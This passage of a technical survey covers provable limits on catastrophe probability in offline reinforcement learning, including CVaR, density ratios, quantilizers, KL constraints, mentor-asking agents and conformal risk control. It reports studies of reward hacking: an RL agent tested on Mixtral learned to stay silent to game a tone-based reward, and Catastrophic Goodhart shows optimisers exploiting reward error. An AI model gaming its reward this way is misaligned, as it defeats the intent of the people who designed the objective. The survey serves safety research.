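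With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimate of F is at most R(π) for every threshold t and every policy π at once. The data determine R(π), which is larger for policies whose actions are rare in the records. A risk measure ρ is L-Lipschitz if an error of R in the distribution changes the score by at most LR. The algorithm picks the policy that maximizes the estimated score minus LR(π). By the same argument as for the three plant foods, the chosen policy's score falls short of the best policy's by at most 2L times R for the best policy, however uncertain the others are.

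If the behaviour policy takes the best policy's action with probability at least β_min in every context, the gap shrinks in proportion to L/√(nβ_min), ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the policy class. For CVaR on rewards between 0 and 1, L is 1/τ. Wan and colleagues define CVaR over the highest rewards, but the same constant applies to the lowest. They argue that no algorithm can achieve a faster rate, assuming that the best policy is at least as good as any other at every reward threshold. This assumption fails for the two routes, because the slow route has the highest CVaR at the 5 per cent level but never earns more than 0.99, whereas the fast route nearly always does. The upper bound does not depend on the assumption.

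For bounding p, the error bound on F is more useful than the bound on the gap. If only catastrophes have a reward of 0, then p = F(0), so

p ≤ estimated F(0) + R(π).

This holds for the learned policy without any conversion, but it would be loose in practice. If the courier firm has 10,000 trips, split evenly at random between the two routes, R is about 0.46. Reducing R to 0.001 would take nearly four billion trips, whereas 3,000 crash-free trips on one route would give the same limit by the rule of three. Large constants in the proof account for some of the difference, and the rest arises because R shrinks as 1/√n even when the event is rare.

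The method does well in the greenhouse, where PEVI's penalties left a tie between lighting the burner during a gas leak and leaving it off. The staff never lit the burner during a leak, so the learner treats lighting it then as certain to earn 0. One recorded leak is then enough for the learner to prefer the safe policy.

### Risk over many steps

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends pessimism to episodes of H steps and considers two objectives. The static objective applies the OCE once, to the total return, while the dynamic objective applies it at every step, to the value of the next state. The dynamic algorithm is PEVI with an OCE in place of the average over next states, and with a penalty that also depends on u. The static algorithm has to track the reward earned so far, because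 the best amount of risk to take now can depend on it.

For a small number of states S and K recorded episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, both gaps are at most about

H² L_u √(C*S/K),

ignoring logarithms. L_u is the steepest slope of u over the possible returns, and C* measures how well the data cover the policy that is best under the risk measure. L_u is 1/τ for CVaR and exp(βH) for entropic risk. The static theorem also assumes deterministic rewards and adds a small rounding error.

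The dynamic objective is not always more cautious than the static one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) describes it as more cautious because a static objective may allow visits to catastrophic states if the total return remains acceptable. But suppose a policy waters damp soil every morning for ten days, with a 1 per cent risk of root rot each night. At the 5 per cent level, the static CVaR is 3.0 and the dynamic one is 4.5, so the static objective is harsher. If instead frost wipes out a day's reward with probability 5 per cent, independently each day, but never kills the plant, the static CVaR is about 7.7. The dynamic one is 0, because frost makes up the worst 5 per cent of each day's outcomes.

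The factor τ in the bound on p applies only to static CVaR. Dynamic CVaR cannot exceed the mean, so for returns scaled from 0 to 1 it gives only p ≤ 1 − v.

### How the data needed grow as τ shrinks

When τ is small, few episodes fall in the tail, so little of the data is relevant to CVaR. The table shows how many of 10,000 episodes fall there, and how much more data it takes to estimate CVaR than to estimate the mean with the same accuracy, if the amount needed grows as 1/τ² or as 1/τ.

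| Level τ | Fast route's CVaR | Tail episodes in 10,000 | Extra data at 1/τ² | Extra data at 1/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.999 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 per cent | 0.98 | 500 | 400 | 20 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0 | 10 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 0 | 0.01 | 10¹² | 1 million |

Both 2026 upper bounds on the amount of data required grow as 1/τ². For learners that collect their own data, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) prove in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that this amount must grow at least as fast as 1/τ, and they give a bandit algorithm that achieves this rate. The algorithm can use a smaller confidence margin because rewards in the tail contribute a variance of at most τ. Wang, Lyu and colleagues' lower bound doesn't help with CVaR because it is zero whenever τ is below 1 − 1/(2H), which is 95 per cent for ten steps.

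The difference between the two rates largely determines whether CVaR helps to bound p. At the 1/τ² rate, the gap in CVaR is proportional to 1/τ. Converting this gap into a bound on p multiplies it by τ, so the statistical error in the bound is the same at every level τ. With H = 10, S = 100 and C* = 2, reducing that error to one in a million takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes, ten times as many as the best theorem on expected return requires.

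If the error shrank at the 1/τ rate, a smaller τ would help. Suppose the best policy always earns 1. With τ set to two in a million, a gap of one half would be enough to show that p is at most one in a million. This would take a few million episodes times the other factors, and the number of episodes would grow as 1/p, as it does for small-loss bounds, instead of 1/p². Neither 2026 theorem proves the 1/τ rate for offline data.

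For dynamic CVaR, the slower rate seems unavoidable. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that 1/τ² is the correct dependence in discounted problems, even with a simulator that can sample any state and action.

Entropic risk can require even more data. Bahrami and colleagues prove that the amount needed in the worst case grows exponentially in β/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the factor that depends on β is about 220 times its risk-neutral value for β = 1, and 1.2 million times for β = 2. Their algorithm's guarantee also requires the optimal policy to visit every state. If that policy never enters a catastrophic state, the guarantee is vacuous unless the designer removes the state from the model.

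The most cautious objective scores a policy by its worst possible outcome. Deng and colleagues show that optimising it with a simulator takes about SA/p_min samples, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability. With 100 states, two actions and a p_min of one in a million, this is about 200 million samples, because the learner has to see the rarest transition at least once. Without a known lower limit on p_min, Mortensen and Talebi's results imply that no fixed number of samples is enough, since an action with no bad outcomes in the data may still carry a risk too small to detect from those samples.

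## Theorems on policies kept close to the data or to a trusted policy

If people have acted in a certain way many times without disaster, a learner that acts similarly inherits some of their safety, even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous. How much depends on how we define similarity.

### The density ratio

Let q be the probability of a catastrophe in an episode run by the policy that produced the data. Suppose that, at every step, the learned policy visits each state and action at most C times as often as the data do. Let c(s, a) be the probability that taking action a in state s causes the episode's first catastrophe. Then, summing over all steps, states and actions,

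p = Σ (frequency under the learned policy) × c(s, a) ≤ C × Σ (frequency in the data) × c(s, a) = Cq.

If q is one in a million and C is 10, p is at most one in 100,000. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is then at most 9.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the old policy.

This limit does not depend on the reward, the action gap or any labels, so it also covers harm that the reward leaves out, such as the deaths of the clinic's patients at home. It does require knowing that q is small. By the rule of three, 3,000 episodes without a catastrophe show only that q is at most 0.001, which limits p to 1 per cent when C is 10.

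The single-policy coverage C* bounds the comparator's catastrophe probability by C*q, but it does not constrain the learned policy. In the greenhouse, C* was 1, but the staff never lit the burner during a gas leak, so a controller that does has an infinite density ratio.

A limit on single choices is also much weaker than a limit on visits. Suppose a plant drowns only if it is watered on all ten mornings. The old owner watered each morning with probability 1/4, so q is about one in a million. A learned policy that waters each morning with probability 1/2 is never more than twice as likely as the old owner to take any action, but it drowns the plant about once in a thousand episodes. Over ten mornings, the ratio of 2 compounds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

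### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which keeps the density ratio within a chosen limit. It ranks a trusted policy's possible plans by estimated reward and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction f of that policy's probability. It then draws one of these plans at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the trusted policy. If f is 10 per cent, each plan it keeps becomes ten times as likely as under the trusted policy, and the rest are never chosen. So C is 1/f, and p is at most q/f.

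The quantilizer reaches this limit when every dangerous plan ranks in the top tenth, which can easily happen if the reward estimate is wrong about precisely those plans. An ordinary maximiser would then choose a dangerous plan every time, while the quantilizer would choose one ten times as often as the trusted policy does.

No policy with the same ratio limit has a higher estimated reward than the quantilizer. Its estimated reward is the mean over the best tenth of the trusted policy's plans, whereas CVaR averages over the worst outcomes. But if the trusted policy would follow an excellent plan once in a thousand episodes, the quantilizer follows it with a probability of at most 1 per cent. The ranking has to cover whole plans, because picking from the top tenth separately at each of ten steps allows a ratio of 10¹⁰.

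A smaller f loosens the limit on harm and may bring no benefit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies an optimiser that, like a quantilizer, samples from a base policy on condition that the measured reward exceeds a threshold. It assumes that measured reward is true utility plus an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the utility's, raising the threshold eventually brings expected utility back down to the base policy's, because the highest measured rewards are almost entirely due to error. If the error has a light enough tail and utility has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases expected utility without limit.

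### Weaker measures of closeness

Many algorithms limit an average of the density ratio instead of its maximum, which makes a very large difference for rare events. Below, P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of an episode x under the learned policy and the trusted policy.

The χ² divergence is the average of (P/Q)² under the trusted policy, minus 1. The chance of a catastrophe under the learned policy is the trusted policy's average of P/Q, counting only catastrophic episodes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

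p ≤ √(average of (P/Q)² × q) = √((1 + χ²) q).

A density ratio of at most 10 implies a χ² divergence of at most 9, but the reverse does not hold. With a divergence of 9 and q equal to one in a million, the inequality gives a limit of √(10q), or about 0.003. This is over 300 times the limit of 10q from the density ratio.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) under the learned policy. Sorting episodes into catastrophes and all others can only reduce it, so

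KL ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The terms p ln p and (1 − p) ln(1 − p) add up to at least −ln 2, and −(1 − p) ln(1 − q) is never negative. Dropping it leaves KL ≥ p ln(1/q) − ln 2, or

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

With a KL divergence of 1, this bound is 1.69/13.8, or about 0.12. The exact worst case is 0.095, so a tighter derivation would not help much. A learned policy can fail in almost one episode out of ten even when its KL divergence from a trusted policy that fails once in a million episodes is only 1.

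| Measure of closeness | Limit | Resulting bound on p | Limit needed to keep p at one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 10 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| χ² divergence | 9 | 0.003 | 0.00008 |
| KL divergence | 1 | 0.12 | 0.000014 |
| Total variation distance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.000009 |

The last column uses exact worst cases. A safer trusted policy lowers the bounds by very different amounts. If q falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the density ratio bound falls by a factor of a million, the χ² bound by a factor of a thousand and the KL bound only by half. If q is zero, the first three measures keep p at zero, but total variation distance still allows p to be as high as 0.1.

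Kwa and colleagues approximate the KL divergence needed to raise a rare event's probability from q to a larger value x as x ln(x/q). Raising it from one in a million to one in a hundred takes a KL divergence of about 0.09. They prove that if rewards under the base policy are heavy-tailed, then for any chosen reward level and KL limit, some policy has an expected reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit. For example, suppose a reward of a million has a probability of one in a trillion under the base policy. Making it happen once in 10,000 episodes raises the average reward by 100, with a KL divergence of about 0.002.

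A bounded or light-tailed reward rules out these runaway averages. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language and found them consistent with light tails. For one of these models, they searched for the text with the highest reward. Producing that text in 1 per cent of cases would raise the KL divergence by about 13 and the average reward by less than 0.03. Offline theorems assume a bounded reward anyway. The 12 per cent limit on p does not depend on heavy tails, so it also applies to bounded rewards.

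### What CQL's penalty implies

D_CQL, CQL's penalty in each state, is a χ² divergence from the behaviour policy. Copying the behaviour policy incurs no penalty, so the policy that maximises CQL's objective must gain at least as much return in the empirical model as it pays in penalties:

average D_CQL ≤ (1 − γ) × (gain in return) / α ≤ 2R_max/α,

if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. If they lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 1/α.

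If catastrophic actions make up at most a fraction q of the records in every recorded state, the learned policy's chance of taking one is at most q + √(q D_CQL) in each state. The square root is concave, so the average over states is at most q + √(q/α). With q at one in a million and α = 0.1, this bound is about 0.3 per cent of steps. With γ = 0.9, or ten steps per episode on average, that is about 0.03 catastrophic actions per episode.

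The form of the optimum gives a better limit. In each state, the policy maximises its average value minus α times D_CQL. Setting the derivative to zero, and allowing for actions that it drops entirely, gives

π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) ≤ 1 + (value of a − average value under π_β) / (2α),

where the values are those in the empirical model, less any later penalties. For watering damp soil, which the policy does not drop at α = 0.1, this holds with equality and gives the 89.6 per cent found earlier. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two values differ by more than 1/(1 − γ), so the ratio is at most

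1 + 1/(2α(1 − γ)).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 51. An action that accounts for one in a million records in each state then accounts for at most 51 in a million of the learned policy's steps, or about 0.0005 per episode. An action never recorded in a state that appears in the data gets zero probability there, because its ratio would be infinite. So the exact optimum of CQL has a bounded density ratio for each action, unlike PEVI.

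This argument assumes that the algorithm finds the exact optimum for a fixed and known α, using a table, which practical versions of CQL do not do. The limits hold in the empirical model, where the policy moves only between recorded states. In the real environment, the policy may reach a state with no records, where the limits do not apply. The catastrophic actions must also be rare in every state, not just overall. An action can have a frequency of one in a million only in a state with at least a million records. If a state has 20 records and one of them shows the dangerous action, the frequency is 5 per cent, and a ratio of 51 sets no limit on the action's probability.

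### The survival instinct

The theorems on return allow a learned policy to leave the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that enough additional pessimism prevents this. Let μ be the distribution that generated the data, and let its support be everything to which it gives a positive probability. With sufficient pessimism and data,

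(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(the policy has left the support by step t) ≤ O(ι),

where ι tends to zero as the degree of pessimism and the amount of data increase. If an episode has a chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step, the left-hand side is the probability that the policy ever leaves the support before the episode ends. So this theorem bounds the probability of an event rather than an average return.

The proof starts from the fact that a pessimistic algorithm never observes rewards outside the data. Its guarantee must therefore hold for every reward function that matches the recorded rewards, whatever values it takes elsewhere. One such function subtracts a large fine λ for each step outside the support. The comparator stays inside the support, so it never pays the fine. If the learned policy's gap under this reward function is at most R, then

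J(comparator) − (J(learned policy) − λ × expected discounted steps outside) ≤ R.

Rearranging, and using the fact that two returns differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1, gives

expected discounted steps outside ≤ (R + 1/(1 − γ)) / λ.

The chance of ever leaving is no greater than this. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and a fine of 1,000, it is at most 1.1 per cent. A larger fine also widens the range of rewards, which can increase R, and bringing R back down takes more data.

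The algorithm behaves as if it were constrained to stay within the data. The result requires only that the data cover the optimal policy, and Li and colleagues show that VI-LCB, PSPI and several other algorithms satisfy the conditions. Even if the recorded rewards are wrong, the policy still tends to stay within the data, though it may perform badly unless every policy that does so is nearly optimal.

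Copying the recorded actions one at a time does not have this effect. If a supervisor stopped some episodes just before an accident, the last recorded actions lead to states that are missing from the data. A sufficiently pessimistic planner avoids these actions for that reason, but an imitator may take them because they are in the records.

Truncation at zero can remove the incentive, which is why PEVI might light the greenhouse burner during a leak. Without truncation, PEVI leaves the burner off, because leaving it off, with one successful record, has a value of −0.59 and lighting it has a value of −1. But a dataset may contain no leaks at all, even though leaks have a positive probability and are therefore in the support of μ. A policy can thus remain within the support and still have no records to guide it during a leak.

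The theorem helps against catastrophes only if they lie outside the support of the data. Li and colleagues state that if the data cover only safe states, and some policy can stay among them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. For example, a houseplant owner's records include dead plants, so a policy can stay within the data indefinitely by killing the plant. For the same reason, Li and colleagues removed every recorded fall from the data when they trained simulated robots with wrong rewards.

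They suggest filtering out unsafe states as a general remedy. This works if each action always has the same outcome, because deleting a fall then also deletes the action that caused it. It can backfire when an action only sometimes causes harm. If the owner deletes the four deaths from 400 records of watering damp soil, 396 records remain and watering damp soil appears perfectly safe. The theorem requires the records to follow the environment's true probabilities, and the filtered records no longer do. For filtering to work, the owner would have to delete every record of watering damp soil, which requires knowing that it is dangerous.

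### Agents that can ask a mentor

If an agent can ask a mentor for help after deployment, the records do not have to cover everything. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that weights a set of possible world-models by their prior plausibility and how well they have predicted events. At each step the agent takes the most probable models until they account for a fraction β of the total weight. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. It defers to the mentor with some probability when the mentor might do much better, and always defers when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

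Let E be an event that has never happened, such as someone pouring boiling water on the plant. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem relies on a second world-model that makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. The two models fit past experience equally well, so their relative weights stay fixed. As long as the second model is among those the agent considers, any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or defer to the mentor.

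The remaining risk is that the twin's weight becomes so small that the agent drops it. Since the twin's weight is a fixed fraction of the true model's, this requires the true model to lose most of its weight, and by a standard inequality for fair bets, the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its initial weight is at most 1/k. The probability that the agent ever causes E, other than through the mentor's own action, is therefore at most

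(1 − β) / (initial weight of the twin).

If the twin's initial weight is one in 100,000, keeping this below 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.9999999. The limit covers the agent's entire lifetime, so unlike a limit on p, it does not grow with the number of episodes. It holds even if nobody tells the agent what E is.

The true world must be among the candidate models, all observed rewards must exceed some positive minimum, and E must be simple enough for a twin to be among the candidates too. In general the agent cannot be computed. Cohen and Hutter reply that an initial period of mentor-led actions could greatly increase the true model's weight, and that better approximations to Bayesian reasoning would also improve approximations to their agent. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking tends to zero, but they do not prove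 how fast.

Respecting precedent is also different from having a limited density ratio. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns more. However close β is to 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer is then certain to become 99 per cent sure eventually that the coin is biased, which is unlikely ever to happen with the mentor alone. If the safety theorem covers this event, then for β close to 1 one of the mentor's own tosses usually takes the observer to 99 per cent. So the theorem may not prevent harm that builds up gradually, because a harmless action by the mentor can complete it.

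In their work on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues don't use Bayesian reasoning, which they criticise for needing both a prior that includes the truth and a computable posterior. They first prove that if the number of questions to the mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, then in the worst case catastrophe becomes almost certain over time, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

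The proof divides situations into many sections, in each of which one of two actions is safe. Learning which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions to a mentor. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrongly in about half of those. In a typical version of the construction, a wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000 and never more than one in 20,000. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000. A learner that watches the mentor for a fixed period and then never asks again has the same problem, and offline learning from a mentor's records is very similar.

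Their positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also assumes local generalisation: if the mentor's action in one situation is used in another, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help unless the mentor has already answered with the proposed action in a nearby situation. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes infrequent, and asking for help in unfamiliar cases limits the harm from each one. Over T steps, the agent's total chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by an amount that shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

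This works much better with few dimensions. Over a million steps with n = 1, the excess risk is about 0.01 and the agent asks on about 10 per cent of steps. With n = 10, the excess risk is 0.5 and the agent asks on 72 per cent of steps. The mentor also has to be extremely safe. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe at each step, the chance of a catastrophe over a million steps is 63 per cent, and an agent with no excess risk has the same chance.

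Plaut and colleagues show that an assumption such as local generalisation is necessary, because without it the agent might have to make no mistakes at all. In a later paper, they extend the approach to agents that also seek reward in environments with irreversible changes. They acknowledge that the agent must measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar ones perfectly. They suggest that an initial offline dataset could considerably reduce how many questions the agent asks, since the mentor would not have to cover every kind of situation after deployment.

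### Staying close to a copy of the trusted policy

In practice, the trusted policy's probabilities are usually unknown, so algorithms stay close to a model of it learned from records. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why this can fail in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose the trusted gardener never pours boiling water on plants, but an imitator trained on the gardener's records does so with a probability of 0.5 per cent. The imitator is a good copy, since the KL divergence from the gardener to the imitator is only 0.005. A learned policy that matches the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it. But the KL divergence from the learned policy to the gardener is infinite, because the learned policy sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under the gardener's policy.

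Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the trusted policy and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Its proof also uses twins. Each model of the gardener has a twin that behaves identically until some new event and then pursues reward by any means. If the additional code takes 20 bits, the twins have at least one millionth of the total weight, and no record from before the event can reduce their share. After the event, a policy can act as the twins would for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 14. Twins therefore make Cohen and Hutter's agent more cautious, but they loosen the constraint on a policy that must stay close to an imitator.

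The penalty does not depend directly on the amount of training data. With more data, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation distance would be even worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this limit, even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy, only actions that are optimal for the flawed reward become more likely.

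They tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral generated the student's replies and also served as the base policy, and they capped the agent's total KL divergence from it in each conversation. With a cap of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, and staying silent added little after that. With a cap of 10, the agent did the same with moderate success. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, although the average KL divergence per word fell.

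An automated judge preferred the base model's conversations to the agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons with a KL cap of 20, and in 85 per cent with a cap of 10. A policy that always does something the base model would do with a probability of one in 22,000 has a KL divergence of 10 from the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student, as the agent did, in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was close to the base model but much further from the people that model imitates. They acknowledge that their theorem describes an unrealistic learner, and that the experiment supports only some steps of the argument. It did not test whether the best policies for a flawed reward are generally simple.

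Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns. If the true model is among these, which can hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole lifetime, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. They do not know how to approximate this imitator in practice, so they could not test it.

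This remedy still has the usual weakness of a KL limit. If the demonstrator causes a catastrophe once in a million episodes, a limit of 1 allows p, the policy's probability of catastrophe, to be nearly 10 per cent. Limiting the density ratio relative to the pessimistic imitator would give a much stronger guarantee. The imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, so if a policy is at most C times as likely as the imitator to produce any episode, it causes a catastrophe with probability at most Cq, apart from the episodes in which it asks for help.

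## Certificates from labelled held-out records

A cap of C on the density ratio limits p to Cq, so the user has to choose C and know q, the trusted policy's failure rate. Records labelled by whether they ended in failure can help with both. A designer can hold these records out of training, test bolder and bolder policies on them, and stop before the failures exceed a target. The guarantee then comes from a statistical test and does not depend on how the policy was learned.

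### Conformal risk control

Suppose the nursery's self-watering pots have a moisture sensor, and a pot waters its plant whenever the dryness reading is above a threshold λ. The sensor is imperfect, so with a low threshold a pot sometimes waters damp soil. The nursery has records of 999 mornings, each with a sensor reading and a label for whether the soil was damp. It wants the chance of watering damp soil on the next morning to be at most α = 1 per cent.

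Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the lowest threshold for which

(total loss on the n records + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here the loss on a record is 1 if the pot would have watered damp soil and 0 otherwise, so the largest possible loss, B, is 1. The rule counts the next morning as a failure before its outcome is known. With 999 records, the nursery can use the lowest threshold at which the pot would have watered damp soil on at most nine of them.

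To see why this works, suppose the nursery could also see the next morning's record. It could then find the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 records is at most α. If the records are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next morning's record is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at that threshold is therefore at most α. The real rule gives the missing record the largest possible loss, so it picks the same threshold or a higher one. Since a higher threshold never increases the loss, the expected loss under the real rule is also at most α, however bad the sensor is.

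The last step fails if raising the threshold can increase the loss, as it would if the loss also counted plants that die of drought. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) requires stability rather than monotonicity. Stability means roughly that no single record has much effect on the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds how far the expected loss can exceed α for any bounded loss.

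### Learn then Test

Conformal risk control gives an averaged guarantee, over sets of records as well as mornings. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give the two-level form, and their method works even if the loss sometimes rises with λ:

1. List the candidate settings in an order chosen in advance, for example from the most cautious to the boldest.
2. For each setting, calculate a p-value, which measures how surprising so few failures would be if the true failure rate were above α.
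3. Accept settings in order as long as the p-value is at most δ, and stop at the first one that fails.
4. Use any accepted setting. If there are none, return nothing.

To accept any bad setting, the procedure must first accept the earliest bad one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted setting has a failure rate of at most α. Because the order is fixed in advance, the procedure does not have to divide δ among the settings the way the insulin algorithm did.

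The stronger guarantee requires a more cautious threshold. With the same 999 records and δ = 0.05, an exact binomial test accepts a threshold only if it would have led to at most four mistakes, rather than the nine allowed under the weaker guarantee.

### Conformal Policy Control

The nursery can tell from each record what any threshold would have done. Records of a policy's actions are less informative, because nobody knows what would have happened after a different action. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, deal with this by reweighting. They start from a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss must be at most α, and an optimised policy π₁ that nobody has tested. For a cap β, each action in context x gets a probability proportional to

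min(π₁(a|x), β π₀(a|x)).

A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy. Each record from the safe policy then gets a weight, which is how many times likelier the capped policy is to take the recorded action. The algorithm raises β from near zero and keeps the last value before the following condition fails:

(weighted loss on the records + w_max B) / (total weight + w_max) ≤ α.

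Here w_max is the largest weight that any action could have. If all the weights are 1, this is the rule from conformal risk control.

For example, the courier firm's old policy takes the fast route on one trip in ten, and its optimised policy takes it on 99 trips in 100. The firm wants at most one crash in 2,000 trips, and has 5,000 crash-free records from the old policy. The rule allows the fast route a weight of about 2.5, because 2.5/5,002.5 is just under 0.0005. The couriers then take the fast route on a quarter of trips and crash about once in 4,000 trips.

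One crash in the records would halve the permitted weight to 1.25. With two crashes, not even the safe policy would pass, but the algorithm would still fall back on it. The theorem assumes that the safe policy always passes, which can only be approximately true when failures are rare and random.

The firm can deploy the new policy by rejection sampling. It draws a route from the old policy, always accepts the fast route, and accepts the slow route one time in three. If it rejects a route, it draws again. The ratio of fast to slow routes among those accepted is 0.1 to 0.3, so a quarter are fast. The corresponding cap β is only 0.033, because β applies before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The density ratio that limits p is the weight of 2.5.

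The theorem states that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε₁,

where ε₁ bounds the average relative change in the cap when one record replaces another. If the loss is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the left-hand side is the probability that the next action is catastrophic. It is an average over contexts, actions and sets of records, so it does not protect any particular context. A policy that acts many times per episode would need a loss that covers the whole episode, and its density ratios would compound from step to step.

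When α is one in a million, the extra term is almost equal to ε₁, so ε₁ would also have to be about one in a million. In the courier example, one crash halves the permitted weight, which suggests that this condition is hard to meet.

The theorem also requires that the contexts keep the same distribution and that every policy give some probability to every action another might take. The weights must be exact, but in practice Prinster and colleagues approximate them and estimate w_max by the largest weight in a sample. That estimate could miss a rare action with a very high weight, which is a serious weakness if such actions are the dangerous ones.

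Their three experiments use moderate targets:

- **Medical answers.** A filter removed low-confidence claims from a chatbot's answers, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Across 25 random splits of the data, the average share stayed at or below each target. The filter kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test did. This experiment tested an extension of conformal risk control, not the capped policy.
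- **Choosing training data.** A program chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, and some choices broke a constraint. With α at 20 per cent, the method kept violations at the target while prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without any control.
- **Designing sequences.** A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80 per cent of proposals became infeasible. Targets above 60 per cent gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

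These results show that the method can keep common failures near a chosen rate, but they don't cover rare catastrophes. Unlike a Seldonian algorithm, which returns a solution only if it passes a test, the method can make an unsafe policy usable by moving it partway back towards the safe one.

### Certified Safety Curation

Another option is to certify the training data and then imitate it. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, call a recorded trajectory unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. Their method needs no cost for individual steps:

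1. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and says which is safer. A network learns from these comparisons to score states.
2. Each trajectory gets the average score of its states.
3. The labeller checks 200 randomly drawn trajectories and marks each as within budget or over it.
4. Learn then Test tries score thresholds in order, from one that keeps the top 15 per cent of trajectories to one that keeps the top 70 per cent.
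5. A policy learns to imitate the selected trajectories. If the first threshold fails, the method refuses to issue a certificate and imitates a cautious selection that it reports as uncertified.

The test is exact because the dataset is finite. Suppose there are 2,000 trajectories, so the top 15 per cent contains 300, and about 30 of the 200 labels fall among them. To certify that at most 25 per cent of the 300 are unsafe, we assume that 76 are unsafe and calculate the hypergeometric probability that a random 30 would contain as few unsafe ones as the labelled 30 do. This probability is below 10 per cent only if at most four of the labelled 30 are unsafe. If 15 per cent of the 300 are actually unsafe, the selection passes only about half the time.

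Haroon and Fleming set the limit α on the unsafe share to 0.25 and δ to 0.1. Four of fifteen simulated robot tasks received a certificate: two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and two navigation tasks, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. The learned policies kept their average cost within budget on twelve of the fifteen, including tasks for which the method issued no certificate.

| Method | Safety information used | Tasks within budget, of 15 |
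|---|---|---|
| Certified Safety Curation | Clip comparisons and 200 labels | 12 |
| Classifier that selects trajectories | 200 labels | 11 |
| Imitation of all truly safe trajectories | A label for every trajectory | 12 |
| CDT, a sequence model | A cost for every step | 5 |
| CPQ, a form of Q-learning | A cost for every step | 4 |
| COptiDICE | A cost for every step | 2 |

The classifier's result suggests that the clip comparisons do little to improve the choice of trajectories. Their main benefit is that they leave all 200 labels for the test. Haroon and Fleming did test simulated labelling errors, but the comparisons and labels came from the simulator's cost function, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with human judgements.

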